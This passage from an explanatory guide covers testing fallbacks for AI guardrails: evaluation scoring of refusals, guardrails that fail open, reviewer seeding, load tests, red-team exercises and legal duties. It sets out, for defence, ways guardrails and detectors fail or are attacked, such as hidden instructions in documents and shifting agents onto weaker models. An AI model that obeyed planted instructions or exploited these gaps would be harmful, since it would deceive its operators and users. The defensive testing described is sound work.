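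A safer design puts the switch in the request's settings and lets only test accounts use it, so that text on a web page can't trigger a refusal. Developers can also test their software with an imitation refusal, but this doesn't test the provider's service, and the imitation can go out of date. For example, Anthropic's older refusal format had no explanation, while the current one includes a category and a description.

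Evaluators face the same problem when they score a model. Inspect is evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refusal in Inspect normally scores zero, which looks the same as a failed attempt at the task. Evaluators can have a fallback model answer instead, and Inspect then records which model produced each answer and how many answers in each test came from the fallback. Evaluators therefore don't need to search the logs for this information, which the first testers of Fable 5 had to do.

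Another Inspect setting turns each refusal into an error. On its own, it stops the evaluation at the first refusal, so evaluators usually need to combine it with an option to record the failure and continue. Even then, an agent's software may catch the error and carry on, which hides the refusal again. Inspect also shows a warning and ignores the fallback setting when a test reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service.

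### Unscreened traffic that looks clean

When a guardrail fails open, an unscreened answer can look exactly like one that passed. Some tests also fail to distinguish the two. For example, Promptfoo has a check for harmless prompts that passes if the guardrail doesn't flag the prompt. Judging by that description, the check would also pass if the guardrail never ran, so a team that tested only for false refusals could get a perfect score with its guardrail switched off.

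A better test is to regularly send a few prompts that the guardrail is known to block. If one gets through, either screening has stopped or someone has changed the settings. The settings should also be checked directly, because the standard command for connecting Model Armor to the Agent Platform sets it only to record violations. The customer has to turn on blocking separately.

Known prompts can miss a brief failure between tests, so the operator should also compare totals:

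answers given = answers with a completed screening + answers recorded as unscreened

If the service gave 100,000 answers, completed 99,400 screenings and recorded 150 skips, 450 answers are missing from the records. On the Agent Platform, customers can make this comparison only if they have turned on logging. Promptfoo also advises treating a partly completed screening as inconclusive, even if the filters that ran found no problem.

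### The receiving judge

To test human reviewers, an operator can seed their queue with cases whose answers it already knows. These should look like ordinary cases and arrive at all hours, in every language the reviewers handle. They also need a hidden marker so that a decision on one can't lead to a real account ban or a report to the police.

Suppose reviewers see 10,000 cases a day, 10 of them harmful, and the operator adds 100 harmful test cases. At two minutes each, the test cases take a little over three hours to review. If reviewers miss 15 of them, their true miss rate is probably between 9% and 23%. A month of tests would make that range much narrower but might include only a few dozen cases in Swahili, so the operator may need to add extra cases in rare languages.

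Seeding also affects the miss rate it is meant to measure, because reviewers who see harmful cases more often may be more alert. In this example, the share of harmful cases in the queue rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. The miss rate may rise again if the operator stops adding test cases after a good result, so they should be a permanent part of the queue. Even then, the measured miss rate is probably too low for new attacks, because the test cases come from attacks that someone has already recognized. The queue also needs harmless test cases, or reviewers could score perfectly by refusing everything.

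A stronger model used as the fallback needs the same kind of test, on cases that the guardrail got wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how it will do on these, because it may share the guardrail's mistakes.

Load tests give misleading results when they assume that requests arrive independently. The review team in the earlier example could handle 500 cases an hour and received 417 on average. If the cases arrived independently, the team would receive more than 500 in a single hour only about once every three years. But one radio programme could lead listeners to send 3,000 Swahili questions in an hour. A realistic test combines an hour of recorded traffic with a burst of similar requests that all need the same few reviewers.

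The operator can run most of this as a simulation, using the time real reviewers took on past cases, and hold an occasional live drill. It should record the longest wait, the number of cases that reach their time limit, and how long the queue takes to return to normal. It should also test a surge and a guardrail outage together, because a sudden rise in traffic can cause both.

The fallback model needs a load test too. Anthropic warns that one step of a conversation can produce several refusals because an agent may delegate work to other agents. If 500 agents each use four helpers and a planted document makes a classifier flag every agent and helper, the fallback model receives 2,500 requests. Planning for one request per user would leave far too little capacity.

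### The whole system

A risk-coverage curve shows how the guardrail's error rate on the cases it decides itself (its selective risk) changes as it hands over more cases. A flat curve means the warning doesn't help find mistakes. The operator should draw a separate curve for each held-out family, since a curve that falls steeply in English may be flat in Swahili.

The curve leaves out mistakes on the cases that the guardrail hands over. Counting those as well,

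overall error rate = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × judge's error rate

In the earlier example, the guardrail kept 80% of cases and was wrong on 2.5% of them. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the rest, the overall error rate is 4%, compared with 8% for the guardrail alone. If the judge is wrong on 30% of the rest, the overall rate is still 8%, so the fallback doesn't reduce errors. The operator should repeat the calculation with each type of error weighted by its severity, because a missed harm and a false refusal are rarely equally bad.

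The next step is a shadow deployment, in which the new fallback reads real traffic and records what it would have done, but doesn't act. This shows how often it would run and how many reviewers it would need, much as Cunningham and colleagues' month of real traffic did for their cascade. To estimate mistakes, someone also has to label a sample of the requests, including some that didn't trigger the fallback. A shadow deployment can't show how users would react to the fallback. Honest users might reword a refused question, and attackers might send more requests of the kind it lets through.

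To test for attacks, the operator can pay outsiders to exploit the fallback. Paying only for forbidden answers would miss some attacks, so the operator should also pay for getting another user's harmless request blocked, filling the review queue, moving an agent onto a weaker model, or running up the cost. Each team should use test accounts and a separate queue so that the test doesn't delay real users.

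The operator should give some teams a version without the fallback for comparison. If teams take 100 hours to get a forbidden answer from that version but only 20 hours with the fallback on, the fallback has made the system easier to attack. Tests with held-out collections can't reveal this. Fomin says such tests don't measure resistance to adaptive attackers, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

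Testers should also run each attack on the model itself to see whether it works. Biswas gave two open models documents containing hidden instructions, and counted an attack as successful only if the model followed the instructions. To exclude behaviour the models would have shown anyway, Biswas subtracted the rate at which it occurred on the same documents without the instructions. The detectors had passed most of the attacks that worked.

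### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness only of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so a fail-safe plan is optional. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes such a plan as a way for a system to interrupt its operation safely when something is wrong or when it is outside set limits. That is close to failing closed, although Waymo's stopped cars show that an interruption isn't always safe.

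The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. An operator that writes down its pass marks before testing is already working this way.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. These systems include those used for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus*. A general chatbot that answers the farmer is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could be.

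The *AI RMF Core* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, deals with unfamiliar inputs more directly. It asks developers to demonstrate that a system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits", but doesn't specify how to test this. NIST is revising the framework.

### Inputs nobody has imagined

Held-out families are new to the guardrail, but they include only those the tester has already thought of, and adding more prompts doesn't change that. If the fallback works on all 60,000 prompts from 20 held-out families, that is closer to 20 tests than to 60,000 as evidence about the next new family. By the earlier formula, the fallback could still fail on up to 14% of new families. The formula also assumes that new families resemble a random draw from the same source as the old ones. An attacker looking for a weakness doesn't choose at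 random, so the true figure could be much higher.

NIST asks developers to document the risks they can't measure. The record of a fallback test should list the languages, topics and attacks that the test covered, so that others can see what it left out.

The operator can also measure what happens when the guardrail and its off-distribution detector both miss an attack. It can switch off the detector, replace the guardrail's verdict with "safe", send the strongest attacks it has, and record the worst result. Nobody has to think of an input that would fool the guardrail. If ordinary software limits a shopping agent to $50 a day, no strange wording can make it spend more, provided the agent can't change the limit. A chatbot has no such limit on the harm an answer can do. If the guardrail and detector both miss a poisoner's question, only the main model's own refusal can stop the answer, and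 an input nobody has thought of may get past that too.
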